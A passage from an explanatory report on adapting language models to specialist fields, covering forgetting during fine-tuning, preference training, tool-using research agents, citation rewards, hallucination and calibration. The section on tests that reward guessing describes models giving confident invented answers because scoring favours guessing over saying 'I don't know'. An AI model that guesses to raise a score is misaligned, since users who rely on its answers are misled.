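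Under certain assumptions, Lin, Wang and colleagues derive a limit on the damage:

$$\text{rise in general loss} \le k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

Here Δ is the improvement the team wants on the specialist task, λ is the size of each training step, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. A lower learning rate reduces λ but doesn't change the first term. The formula therefore allows for some damage however slowly the model trains, and general ability did still fall in some of the experiments.

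A second result is that, for a fixed amount of acceptable damage, the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the average number of hard tokens per example. Hard tokens are those to which the model gives a low probability. An answer with four times as many of them calls for steps half as large. This fits the shopping task, where models trained to give only a label tolerated a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, while models trained to write out their reasoning did better at 10⁻⁶. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that the limit on forgetting at each step is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the loss on that batch. It proposes lowering the rate when the loss is high.

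Lin, Wang and colleagues also propose giving hard tokens less weight in the loss. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, this raised the average general accuracy of models trained on the clinical task from 69.2 to 71.7 per cent, but lowered their accuracy on the task itself from 53.4 to 50.1 per cent. The method has not worked reliably elsewhere. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge*, it prevented forgetting in a 3-billion-weight Qwen model trained on one dataset, but the model lost coding ability when trained on another. The method also failed to prevent forgetting in three larger models. Lin, Wang and colleagues' comparison with LoRA needs similar caution, because LoRA scored only 18.1 per cent on the clinical task at a learning rate one-hundredth of the one K2's makers used with LoRA.

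The two teams' experiments differ in several ways that could explain their conclusions.

| | Thomson | Lin, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model before fine-tuning | Large Qwen model, after further pre-training and merging | General models with 3 or 4 billion weights |
| Examples | Broad mixture, with general replay | One narrow task at a time, without replay |
| Learning rate | Not given for the supervised trials | 10⁻⁶, compared with higher rates |
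| General ability measured by | A wide set of tests | Mainly three tests, of following instructions, mathematics and coding |
| Next stage | Reinforcement learning | None |

Without Thomson's learning rate, nobody can tell whether a lower one would have avoided the problem. Low learning rates may also explain part of preference training's good record. When Chen and colleagues earlier used preference training to change the model's political values, they tried rates of 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁷, far below the low rate that Lin, Wang and colleagues recommend. A fair test would train the same model by both methods, each at its best rate. Until someone publishes one, a team with a small model and a narrow task has good reason to try supervised fine-tuning at a low learning rate first, but a team with a large model that has already had extensive post-training has more to lose from it.

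The wording of the answers matters too. *IndustryLLM* compares two copies of an industrial purchasing model fine-tuned on the same prompts, one with the original answers and one with answers from another model. The new answers raised the score on one coding test by 8.6 points and lowered it on another by 1.8. The experiment ran only once, and the new answers differed in length from the originals, so the two copies didn't receive equal amounts of training.

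### Preference training with an imitation term

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method used for Thomson, trains on a prompt x with a better answer y⁺ and a worse one y⁻. It compares the model in training with a frozen reference copy:

$$h(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

This is positive if the model has become more likely to write the answer and negative if it has become less likely. Dividing by the length keeps long answers from dominating. The loss for one pair is then

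$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(x,y^+)-h(x,y^-)]\big)+\alpha\,L_{\text{SFT}}(x,y^+)$$

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the gap between the two answers. The first term falls as that gap widens. The second is the ordinary supervised loss on the better answer, so Thomson's makers still trained with that loss even though they dropped supervised fine-tuning as a separate stage.

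An invented example shows why they needed the imitation term. At the start, h is zero for both answers and the first term is 0.69. Suppose that β is 10 and that training lowers h to −0.05 for the better answer and −0.15 for the worse one. The first term falls to 0.31, even though the model is now about 5 per cent less likely to produce each token of the better answer. The imitation term penalises this drop in likelihood. Chen and colleagues gave α a high value for collections with strict facts or formats, and a low value or zero where many answers could be good, as with style or the refusal of malicious requests.

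### Using expert documents as answer keys

Preference training needs pairs of answers, and paying lawyers to write them all by hand is too expensive. Chen and colleagues started from documents that experts had already written and derived questions that those documents could answer.

A language model first checks whether a document has enough substance, rejecting introductory passages and strings of citations. It then writes a question of one of nine types. General reasoning questions make up 30 per cent of the total. Other types ask what would change if the facts were different, whether a claim holds, or how a judge, a lawyer or a layperson would approach the matter. Each question must include all the facts and legal authorities needed to answer it, because the answering model is not given the document.

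Take the court opinion on prison transfers described earlier. A question might set out a prisoner's situation, quote the rule on habeas corpus and ask whether the prisoner can stop a planned move. The team collects answers from strong outside models, from the model in training and from a guided procedure called Reasoning with Grounded Critique:

1. A critic model reads the document and restates its argument in a form that fits the question.
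2. The model in training, working from the question alone, plans an approach without answering.
3. The critic compares the reasoning so far with the document and gives one hint. It may tell the model to carry on, add a missing point, correct a mistake or stop. Here it might point out that the model has overlooked the exception for a sharp increase in restriction.
4. The model extends its reasoning, and steps 3 and 4 repeat until the critic says stop or the allowed rounds run out.
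5. The model writes its answer from the question and its own reasoning.

A judge model then picks a better and a worse answer from the whole collection. It can check answers against the document, so it can reject one that sounds convincing but contradicts the source. The model in training writes the guided reasoning itself, so the text stays close to its usual style and should contain fewer of the hard tokens that Lin, Wang and colleagues associate with forgetting.

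The procedure requires no expert once the documents exist, but it depends on the documents being right for the question. If a later court has overturned an opinion, the answer key is out of date, and the judge may reward a wrong answer because it matches the key. The critic and judge can also misread a document.

A second method maps the facts, issues and rules in a document and the links between them. One published example uses a court opinion about prosecutors accused of directing a police investigation. The prompt contains the facts and a question about which rules apply. The better answer contains three rules that the opinion connects to those facts or to the issue, including the limits on prosecutors' immunity. The worse answer contains two rules about the liability of local government and of officials acting for the state. These are plausible distractors because they come from the same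 opinion but apply to a different issue.

Chen and colleagues combined these pairs with general ones in mathematics, science, safety, languages and following instructions, to restore abilities that earlier stages had weakened. They searched for the best proportions on a 35-billion-weight model before moving to the large one. The mixture that worked best on the small model was worse for the large model than one the team had chosen by hand, so they had to continue the search at full size.

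The first round of preference training raised Thomson's scores by 5.6 per cent in legal summarisation, 4.7 per cent in legal reasoning and 9.1 per cent in multilingual tests, compared with the model just before it. Coding fell by 2.9 per cent and writing by 3.3 per cent, so preference training also caused some forgetting. Chen and colleagues' results for this round don't include a supervised run for comparison. A second round focused on research with tools, followed by reinforcement learning with rewards that covered citations and tool use.

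## Connecting the model to tools and search

Fine-tuning teaches a model to answer questions, but the answers still come from its weights, which stay fixed after training and can't show where a fact came from. Tools such as search engines and databases supply new text when someone asks a question. The model has to learn when to use these tools, how to word its queries and what to do with the results.

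### The loop of thought, action and result

Most systems follow a pattern called ReAct. The model writes a thought about what information it needs, then an action naming a tool, then the input for that tool. Ordinary software reads this request, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input text. The model then either writes another request or gives its final answer.

Lin and colleagues used about 10,000 examples to teach GeoGalactica this pattern. They took most kinds of example from ToolBench, a public collection, choosing those that used arXiv, Bing web search, databases, weather reports or the calculation service WolframAlpha. They added their own examples of searching the geoscience literature and mixed all of these with general instructions. Because tool results take up space, they allowed 2,048 tokens per example, four times the limit in ordinary fine-tuning.

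The loss leaves out everything the model didn't write:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here m is 1 for tokens in the thoughts, actions, inputs and final answer, and 0 for tokens in the question and the tool results. If m were also 1 for the tool results, training would reward the model for predicting what a search engine returns, which is close to training it to make up search results.

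In one published example, the question is how geologists study fossils. The prompt describes the available tools and instructs the model to use only the information they return. The model first writes that it should search for papers on the subject. It then calls the geoscience search with almost the same words as the question and requests the first page of results. The tool returns a short passage about dating rocks and fossils from the radioactive decay of elements such as potassium and carbon. The model writes that it now has the answer, and replies that geologists use radiometric dating to establish the age of rocks and fossils.

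The passage supports that reply, but the question was broader. Geologists also compare the anatomy of fossils and examine the rock layers that contain them. A second search could have found this, but the model stopped after one. The prompt also describes four tools but includes only one of them in its list of permitted actions, along with a code tool that it never describes. Lin and colleagues tested GeoGalactica on exams and had geoscientists rate its answers, but they didn't measure whether tools improved its answers.

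### Planner, researchers and report writer

Thomson's research system divides the loop among several roles, using the same model with a different prompt for each. Chen and colleagues adapted it from DeerFlow, an open-source research program.

1. A planner splits the question into topics, usually three to five, and states what evidence each one needs.
2. A separate researcher works on each topic, using the ReAct loop with a limited number of tool calls. It sees the original question and its own topic, but not the other topics or what the other researchers have found.
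3. The planner reads the combined findings and either orders another round of research to fill gaps or decides that there is enough. The system limits the number of rounds.
4. A report writer, which has no tools, turns the findings into a report with a citation for each claim.

The researchers work in isolation mainly because legal and regulatory documents often exceed 50,000 tokens, and a model that reads several in full may have no room left to write. For the same reason, a model shortens each long document to the parts relevant to the researcher's topic and keeps the citations. But if the planner misses an issue, no researcher covers it, and if the shortening removes an exception to a rule, the report writer can't check the original document.

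Training a system with several roles is hard because a poor report doesn't show which role went wrong. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by using two stages of reinforcement learning. In the first, they gave the model partly completed research from earlier runs and rewarded single steps, such as planning, shortening a document or writing the report. In the second, one copy of the model did every step from question to report and was rewarded for the final result.

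In both stages, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and the training program compares each attempt's reward r with those of the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If all the attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

Chen and colleagues then put the model trained on whole tasks back into the system with separate roles and compared it with the earlier version. The average score for claims supported by their citations rose from 0.62 to 0.80, and the newer version won on 30 of 45 questions. Completeness rose from 0.71 to 0.79, but that gain is less certain because the newer version won on 23 questions, lost on 17 and tied on 5. The reports also became slightly less concise.

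### Rewards for complete and supported answers

To score completeness, experts write a list of points that a good answer must contain and, separately, points that would merely help. A language model checks the report against each one and gives 1 for a point it covers, 0.5 for partial coverage and 0 otherwise. In the published test, helpful points count as extra credit:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{score on required points} + \text{score on helpful points}}{\text{number of required points} + \text{score on helpful points}}$$

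A report that fully covers eight of ten required points, partly covers another, and includes one helpful point scores (8.5 + 1) / (10 + 1), or 0.86.

In one example, a former employee sues a New York employer for defamation after a bad reference. One item on the list requires the report to explain that pure opinion is protected, but that an opinion implying facts unknown to the reader is not. The judging model marked this item as covered, but the sentence that Chen and colleagues present as satisfying it mentions only that pure opinion is protected. The missing half may well decide the case of an employer who called someone bad at the job.

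For citations, another model breaks the report into separate claims and compares each with the sources cited in the same paragraph. Each claim then earns a score:

| Result of the check | Score |
|---|---|
| The source supports the claim | 1.0 |
| The source supports part of it | 0.5 |
| The claim has no citation | 0.1 |
| The source is irrelevant | 0.05 |
| The source contradicts the claim | 0 |

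A claim without its own support can still earn full marks if it follows from other claims that passed the check, so the model doesn't need to repeat a citation in every sentence. A report with one supported claim, one that follows from it, one irrelevant citation and one contradiction scores (1 + 1 + 0.05 + 0) / 4, or about 0.51.

Other rewards check that each cited document exists, that a written citation and its link lead to the same document, and that the format is right. Another discourages citing the same source repeatedly, so a report that cites one authority twice and nothing else scores 0.71 for variety instead of 1. In the second stage, Chen and colleagues used the citation rewards only for the smaller model, Thomson-1.0-Small.

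During the first stage, the share of that model's claims supported by their sources rose from 47 to 65 per cent. Claims with no citation fell from 13 per cent to about 1 per cent, and irrelevant citations fell by about 5 percentage points to 14 per cent. The share of contradicted claims hardly changed. The scoring scale may be partly responsible, because it gives a contradiction almost the same score as an irrelevant citation and so does little extra to discourage contradictions.

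### What the company's databases added

The first published comparison varied both the model and the material it could search. *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* (Hron and Schwarz, 2026) describes 53 legal research questions written by the company's experts. Thomson searched Westlaw and Practical Law, the company's collection of guidance for lawyers, while its rivals searched the web through the Brave search engine. According to Kardos-Nyheim, Thomson scored 0.83 for factuality and two rivals scored 0.65 and 0.68, with little difference in completeness. "Factuality" here means that the cited sources support the claims. The scoring slightly disadvantages web search, because the checker ignores any source it can't open, and some websites block such programs.

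LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026) objects that this tests the databases more than the model. Hron replied that the company had also given four models the same content, using a simpler set-up than its commercial product. Their overall scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.91, and Thomson scored 0.89, so at least one general model did better. The legal research scores in the technical report are similar, at 88.9 for Thomson and 90.8 for Claude Opus 4.8.

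At the launch in August, the company showed results for Thomson, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, first with web access only and then with company content. LawNext quotes Andrew Bean, the head of evaluations, as saying at the briefing that Thomson was "certainly not the leader yet" with web access. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* reports that Thomson was roughly 15 points behind both rivals on factuality with web access only, and narrowly ahead of both with company content. Thomson therefore gained at least 15 points more from the company content than its rivals did.

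Bean attributes this to training the model on the company's own tools. If he is right, a specialist may lose much of its advantage when its owner changes the search engine. The chart also left out Opus 4.8, which scored higher than Thomson on both measures in legal research with the company's tools.

Chen and colleagues also asked 35 legal editors to compare answers without knowing which system had written them. In one part of this study, the editors compared answers from the full Thomson system with answers from reduced versions of it.

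| Reduced version | Questions | Full system preferred | No preference | Reduced version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools or detailed instructions | Legal | 41% | 19% | 40% |
| | General | 42% | 36% | 22% |
| News search only | Legal | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| | General | 32% | 28% | 39% |

On legal questions, the editors liked the model without tools as much as the full system. They clearly preferred the full system to a model that could search only the news, which suggests that an unsuitable tool can be worse than none. Many of the study's legal questions were general ones that a strong model may answer well from memory, and an editor can prefer an answer without checking its citations. A firm that judges a research system by asking its lawyers which answers they like could therefore fail to find out whether it is getting the benefit it is paying for.

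### What search cannot repair

Search can only return documents that match the query, as GeoGalactica's answer about fossils shows. The model may also find a good document and misuse it. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested for this in commercial legal research products that use retrieval. They count an answer as a hallucination if it gets the law or the facts wrong, or if it describes the law correctly but cites a real source that doesn't support the claim. The researchers call the second kind "misgrounded", as quoted in infoDOCKET's *New Findings AI on Trial* (2024). It is harder to notice because the link works and the statement is true.

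The researchers wrote more than 200 open-ended legal questions and registered them before testing, so they couldn't pick questions to suit the results. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* reports that Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave incorrect information more than 17 per cent of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research more than 34 per cent. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) puts the rate at 43 per cent for GPT-4, the general model in the comparison. The products differed in more than their access to documents, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. Westlaw's error rate was also about twice that of Ask Practical Law AI, although Thomson Reuters owns both.

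These rates are out of date. The study first appeared in 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that it tested older versions of the products. Newer tests use different questions and scoring, so they can't show how far the error rates have fallen, but they still find many failures. Astra for Law, as noted earlier, failed the correctness check on nearly half of its questions. Vals AI, an independent tester, gave Thomson 73.4 per cent on its Legal Research Bench, averaged over three runs. The score rose to 78.6 per cent when the model wrote three answers and combined them into one, which uses more computing for each question.

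A third failure occurs when the system retrieves a genuine source that does not apply to the question. For example, a user in California may ask whether an employer can enforce a clause in a contract, and the system may answer from a sound Ohio court decision. The decision supports every sentence in the answer, but it applies the wrong state's law. Similarly, the system may answer a question about this year's tax return from guidance for an earlier year. A checker that only compares claims with their sources would pass both answers.

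Developers can reduce this risk by storing each document's date and jurisdiction and filtering searches by them. Thomson's system can limit a search by jurisdiction, but this only works if the user states the jurisdiction or the model asks for it. Chen and colleagues also rewarded the model for identifying passages that overrule others. They tested whether it refuses to rely on an overruled case when the user presses it to, and whether it notices that a question lacks a necessary fact, such as the jurisdiction. Thomson scored 60.3 on these two tests combined, compared with 66.7 for its starting model, Qwen3.5-397B, and 78.2 for Opus 4.8. The change to Qwen's political values had cut the score to 42.2, and later training recovered about 18 points of that loss.

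### Does specialist training still help when search is good?

Thomson Reuters argues that training a model on its content produces gains that access to the content alone does not. The best published evidence on this comes from running different models in the same research system with the same tools. Snowdon is Qwen after the company changed the model's political values but before the specialist training.

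| Field | Measure | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law (53 questions) | Claims supported by sources | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| | Completeness | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Tax (48 questions) | Claims supported by sources | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| | Completeness | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| News (100 questions) | Claims supported by sources | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| | Completeness | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

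Chen and colleagues emphasise the improvement over Snowdon, but much of that improvement restores performance lost in the change of values. Compared with Qwen, Thomson covered more of the necessary points in all three fields and supported its claims slightly less well. A difference of two or three points on about 50 questions may be chance, but the 12-point gain in tax completeness is less likely to be.

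Further pre-training could have contributed to that gain. A model trained on the field's texts can raise an issue the user didn't mention and search for it in the right terms, whereas a search engine only responds to the queries it receives. But Thomson's training also included research practice with these tools, and the second stage of that practice alone raised completeness by 8 points in the earlier comparison, so the scores can't show how much the specialist corpus contributed.

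The EntiGraph experiment described earlier separates the two more clearly. Training on the rewritten texts raised the model's score by 16.7 points without retrieval, but by only 2.2 points with it. Retrieval made most of the training's benefit redundant, at least where it nearly always found the right text.

The main evidence against specialist training comes from general models with the same tools. Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 both had higher overall research scores than Thomson in law, tax and news, without any training on the company's private archive. The case for training is stronger for smaller models. Thomson-1.0-Small scored 78.6 in tax research, compared with 68.0 for Qwen3.6-35B, the model it started from. Its lead was only 3 points in law and about 1 in news, and all three gains include the effect of tool training.

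Search can also be taught during pre-training. Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, inserted search queries and their results into ordinary documents at points where a search would help to predict the text that followed. They trained models of 360 million to 3.3 billion weights from scratch on these documents, leaving the search results out of the loss, as GeoGalactica's makers had done. These models did better on factual questions than conventional models trained with the same amount of computing, and they kept an advantage after both kinds were fine-tuned to use search. A 1.4-billion-weight model trained this way matched or beat a conventional 3.3-billion-weight model.

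These were small general models trained on Wikipedia and educational web pages, so the result may not hold when search is added to a large model's specialist corpus. The method also made the models more likely to follow a retrieved document that contradicted what they had learned. This is useful when the document is newer than the training data, but harmful when the search returns an overruled case.

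For a team that already has good search, the published results support training the model to use it before trying further pre-training. To find out whether a specialist corpus would add anything, the team could further pre-train one of two copies of a small model, give both the same tool training, and compare their answers when they use the same search engine. The test should include questions that leave out an important issue, since knowledge in the weights is most likely to improve on search there.

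## Finding and reducing confident errors

Good search reduces how much a model has to write from memory, but the model may still fill gaps with plausible guesses. An early public example was Galactica, the scientific model from which Lin and colleagues later built GeoGalactica. Meta opened a demo on 15 November 2022 and withdrew it within three days, after users posted research papers it had invented, some credited to real scientists, and an encyclopaedia-style article about the history of bears in space. The case shows the danger of a model that writes like an expert, because readers often take clumsy writing as a sign of ignorance, and fluent errors lack that warning. It isn't direct evidence about further pre-training, since Meta trained Galactica from scratch on scientific text.

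### Fluent style, missing facts

The training loss weights every token equally, and most tokens in a geology paper are part of wording found in thousands of other papers. The age of a particular rock layer, however, may appear in only one. A model can therefore reduce its loss substantially by learning how geologists write before it learns much of what they found.

Two experiments described earlier give some support to this for further pre-training itself. Doll and colleagues' German medical models seemed to improve in answer quality sooner than in exam accuracy, and the model that Yang and colleagues trained on unaltered texts made many false claims in its summaries. Neither team measured how confident the models were.

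Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical reason to expect such errors. They consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from any pattern. If a fifth of the facts in a sample turn up only once, about a fifth of the next questions will concern facts that the sample missed. With 99 per cent probability, a raw model's error rate on such facts is at least

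$$s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, m is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With s at 20 per cent and 10 million examples, the minimum is about 15 per cent, less δ. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 0.9, so the formula no longer sets a minimum above zero, even though the facts are no easier to learn.

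The result is a concern for specialist corpora, since many findings appeared at most once in GeoGalactica's training data. But many specialist facts aren't arbitrary. A chemist can partly predict a mineral's properties from its composition, and a model may do the same. Nobody has measured the share of facts that appear only once in GeoGalactica's or Thomson's corpus and compared it with the model's errors.

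### Learning unfamiliar facts during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adds its own risk when the training answers contain facts the model didn't learn in pre-training. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* with PaLM 2-S, a general model from Google. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each factual question with ten different prompts and collected 170 answers per question. If none of the 170 was right, they classed the fact as unknown, and 36 per cent of the questions fell into this group. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on question sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each copy on other questions.

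The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and the harm came as they learned them. A simple formula described the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3K - 8.3U$$

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. In a set with half of each, learning all the known facts adds about 3.7 points and learning all the unknown ones takes away about 4.2. The worst damage was in a copy fine-tuned only on unknown facts. At its best stopping point, it correctly answered 95.6 per cent of the questions that the raw model had reliably answered correctly, but after full training this fell to 55.8 per cent. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training set.

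Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a habit of answering without any basis in what it knows. But they used only one model, and later work points to another main cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in three newer models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. They then taught a model which countries a set of invented places were in. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real city names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. After 10,000 such facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 10.3 points with the city-like names and 2.1 with the codes. After a million, it had fallen by 39 points with the city-like names and at most 4 with the codes.

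If the model had only picked up a habit of guessing, the codes should have done as much harm. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations, so training a model to place Bergadena in Greece also makes it more likely to place Milan there. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that newly learned answers become more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

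Neither team tested a specialist model, but it is reasonable to expect interference in one. Specialist fields are full of similar names, such as those of minerals, drugs and parties to lawsuits, and GeoGalactica's fine-tuning material drew on databases of obscure mineral facts. The teams also did not test further pre-training, which usually presents a fact inside a passage of prose, among billions of other tokens and often with replay.

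### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models favour guessing over answering "I don't know". If a right answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, even a guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its marking scheme could still rank "I don't know" below an answer with some invented content.

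The exam questions that developers use to judge medical and geoscience models reward guessing in much the same way. A team that chooses its corpus, mixture and stopping point by exam score will tend to select the version that guesses most successfully. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect if it gives a refusal and an error the same reward. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search fails.

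### Measuring calibration

A model's confidence can be measured by the probability it gives to its answer, by a number it states in its response, or by how often it repeats the answer when asked several times. These measures can disagree for the same model, so anyone reporting calibration has to name the one they used. Many evaluations don't measure calibration. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 519 healthcare studies in which 95.4 per cent measured accuracy and 1.2 per cent measured calibration.

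The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts answers into bands by confidence, often ten bands of equal width, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 600 answers at 90 per cent confidence, of which 78 per cent are right, and 400 at 60 per cent confidence, of which 55 per cent are right. Then

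$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.12 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.092$$

Confidence differs from accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points. More alarmingly, 132 answers given at 90 per cent confidence are wrong.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence figures are useless. The same model gets 68.8 per cent of all its answers right, so if it reported 68.8 per cent confidence every time, its ECE would be zero, but the figures wouldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Testers therefore also measure AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and this model scores 0.63.

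### Deciding when to abstain

The right threshold for answering depends on what an error costs. If a right answer gains one point, a wrong one loses c points and abstaining scores zero, then an answer with probability p of being right is worth giving when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right one gains, the model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent confident. Kalai and colleagues propose stating such a threshold, t, in the instructions of ordinary tests and deducting t/(1−t) points for each error. Their text gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75 per cent, but their formula gives 3.

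With a penalty of 3, the model in the example would lose 248 points by answering everything. If it withheld the answers it rates at 60 per cent, it would gain 72 points, from 468 right answers and 132 wrong ones. With a penalty of 4, the threshold for answering rises to 80 per cent. The model would still give the answers it rates at 90 per cent, but only 78 per cent of them are right, so its overconfidence would make it lose 60 points even if it followed the rule exactly.

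### How training changes calibration

Raw models are often well calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion weights on four sets of questions. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Raw models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. Models with later instruction training often weren't, and neither were raw models that reasoned step by step before answering.

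Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the good results to the training loss. If a raw model were 70 per cent confident on questions where it was right only 60 per cent of the time, it could lower its loss by moving some probability to other answers, so training should close the gap. This works only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with a given answer, and it usually can't when it has to reason its way to the answer.

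Later training uses other goals. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction tuning and training on human preferences worsen calibration even when they improve accuracy. Instruction-tuned models are also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Fine-tuning was already known to damage calibration. In *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, He, Chen and Zhu (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on pairs of questions and then gave it unrelated Wikipedia text. After three passes of training, its average confidence on that text was close to 100 per cent.

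Further pre-training uses the same loss as the original pre-training, so by Nakkiran and colleagues' argument a raw model should stay calibrated on questions that resemble its specialist corpus. This is an inference, and some evidence weighs against relying on it. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares 240-million-weight models pre-trained on different web collections. One collection raised accuracy on tests of logical inference by 5 points, but the correlation between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.68 to −0.12. These models were tiny, but the result suggests that a change of text can make a model more accurate while making its confidence less informative. We also can't rely on the argument for Thomson, because its starting model had already been through instruction training.

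Evidence from law is older and covers only small classifiers. In *Parameter-Efficient Legal Domain Adaptation*, Li, Bhambhoria and Zhu (2022) adapted RoBERTa to legal text by training an added component about 0.1 per cent of the model's size. With few labelled examples, the adapted model was calibrated as well as LEGAL-BERT or better. LEGAL-BERT is also a legal specialist, so the comparison does not show whether training on legal text improves or worsens calibration.

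### Calibration and false answers in medical models

Medicine has the most recent studies of specialist models, and their results look bad for those models. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, tested a medically fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 on hospital notes. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) and *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) cover models that answer questions about medical images. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) includes BioMistral, Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, three text models trained on medical literature.

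| Specialist | General model | Measure | Specialist's result | General model's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | Its starting model | Accuracy in recognising medical jargon | 53.1% | 58.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-med-7B | Molmo-7B | Average ECE on image questions | 0.443 | 0.277 |
| Medical image models | General image models | Median share of answers without hallucination | 51.3% | 76.6% |
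| BioMistral, Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, 7B each | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Hallucination rate | 44.6–57.3% | 20.8% |

Only the first row is a paired comparison, and it concerns fine-tuning. In that test, the two models gave different answers on 565 of 2,990 items. The specialist was wrong on 368 of these, and all but one of those errors were ordinary terms it had labelled as jargon. It was also most clearly overconfident when its confidence was high, which is when a doctor would be most inclined to trust it. On a second task, choosing the right definition of a term, the specialist scored 74.1 per cent and the other model 76.1 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

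The last row does include models made by further pre-training, but they started from LLaMA, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all older than the general model beside them, so much of the gap may be due to age. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem, because the medical models it tested were among the older models, which had low resistance to hallucination. In the third row, the medical models did about as well as the general ones on ordinary performance (88.7 against 85.2 per cent, not a significant difference), so conventional accuracy tests would have missed the weakness.

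In *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026), two general image models each beat a medical model of the same size on every type of image. LLaVA-1.5 beat LLaVA-Med, and Qwen3-VL beat MedGemma, though Qwen3-VL and MedGemma come from different families. But every general model tested in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) was also overconfident on medical images, and larger models were no better. Buyers shouldn't take the word "medical" in a model's name as evidence of caution, but these studies don't establish that further pre-training causes overconfidence.

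### Thomson's factuality scores

Thomson allows a closer look at the stages of training. Chen and colleagues include a factuality score among their tests of general ability, separate from their checks on whether research reports match their sources. Models could search only when the test provided for it.

| Size | Qwen starting model | Snowdon, after the change of political values | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
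| Large | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Small | 58.8 | 59.3 | 61.1 |

Chen and colleagues report forgetting only in coding, yet the large model's factuality score ended 2.5 points below its starting model's. Changing the model's values, before the specialist training, lowered the score by 4.5 points, and the later stages raised it by 2.0. The small model gained 2.3 points overall, 1.8 of them over Snowdon. On these figures, specialist training with replay, merging and preference training does not necessarily make a model less factual, and changing its values may be the more dangerous step.

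Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish wrong answers from refusals. To separate them, a tester can take the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculate the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. Testers need to read this rate alongside accuracy, because a model can lower it by declining questions it would have answered correctly.

### Keeping unfamiliar facts out of fine-tuning

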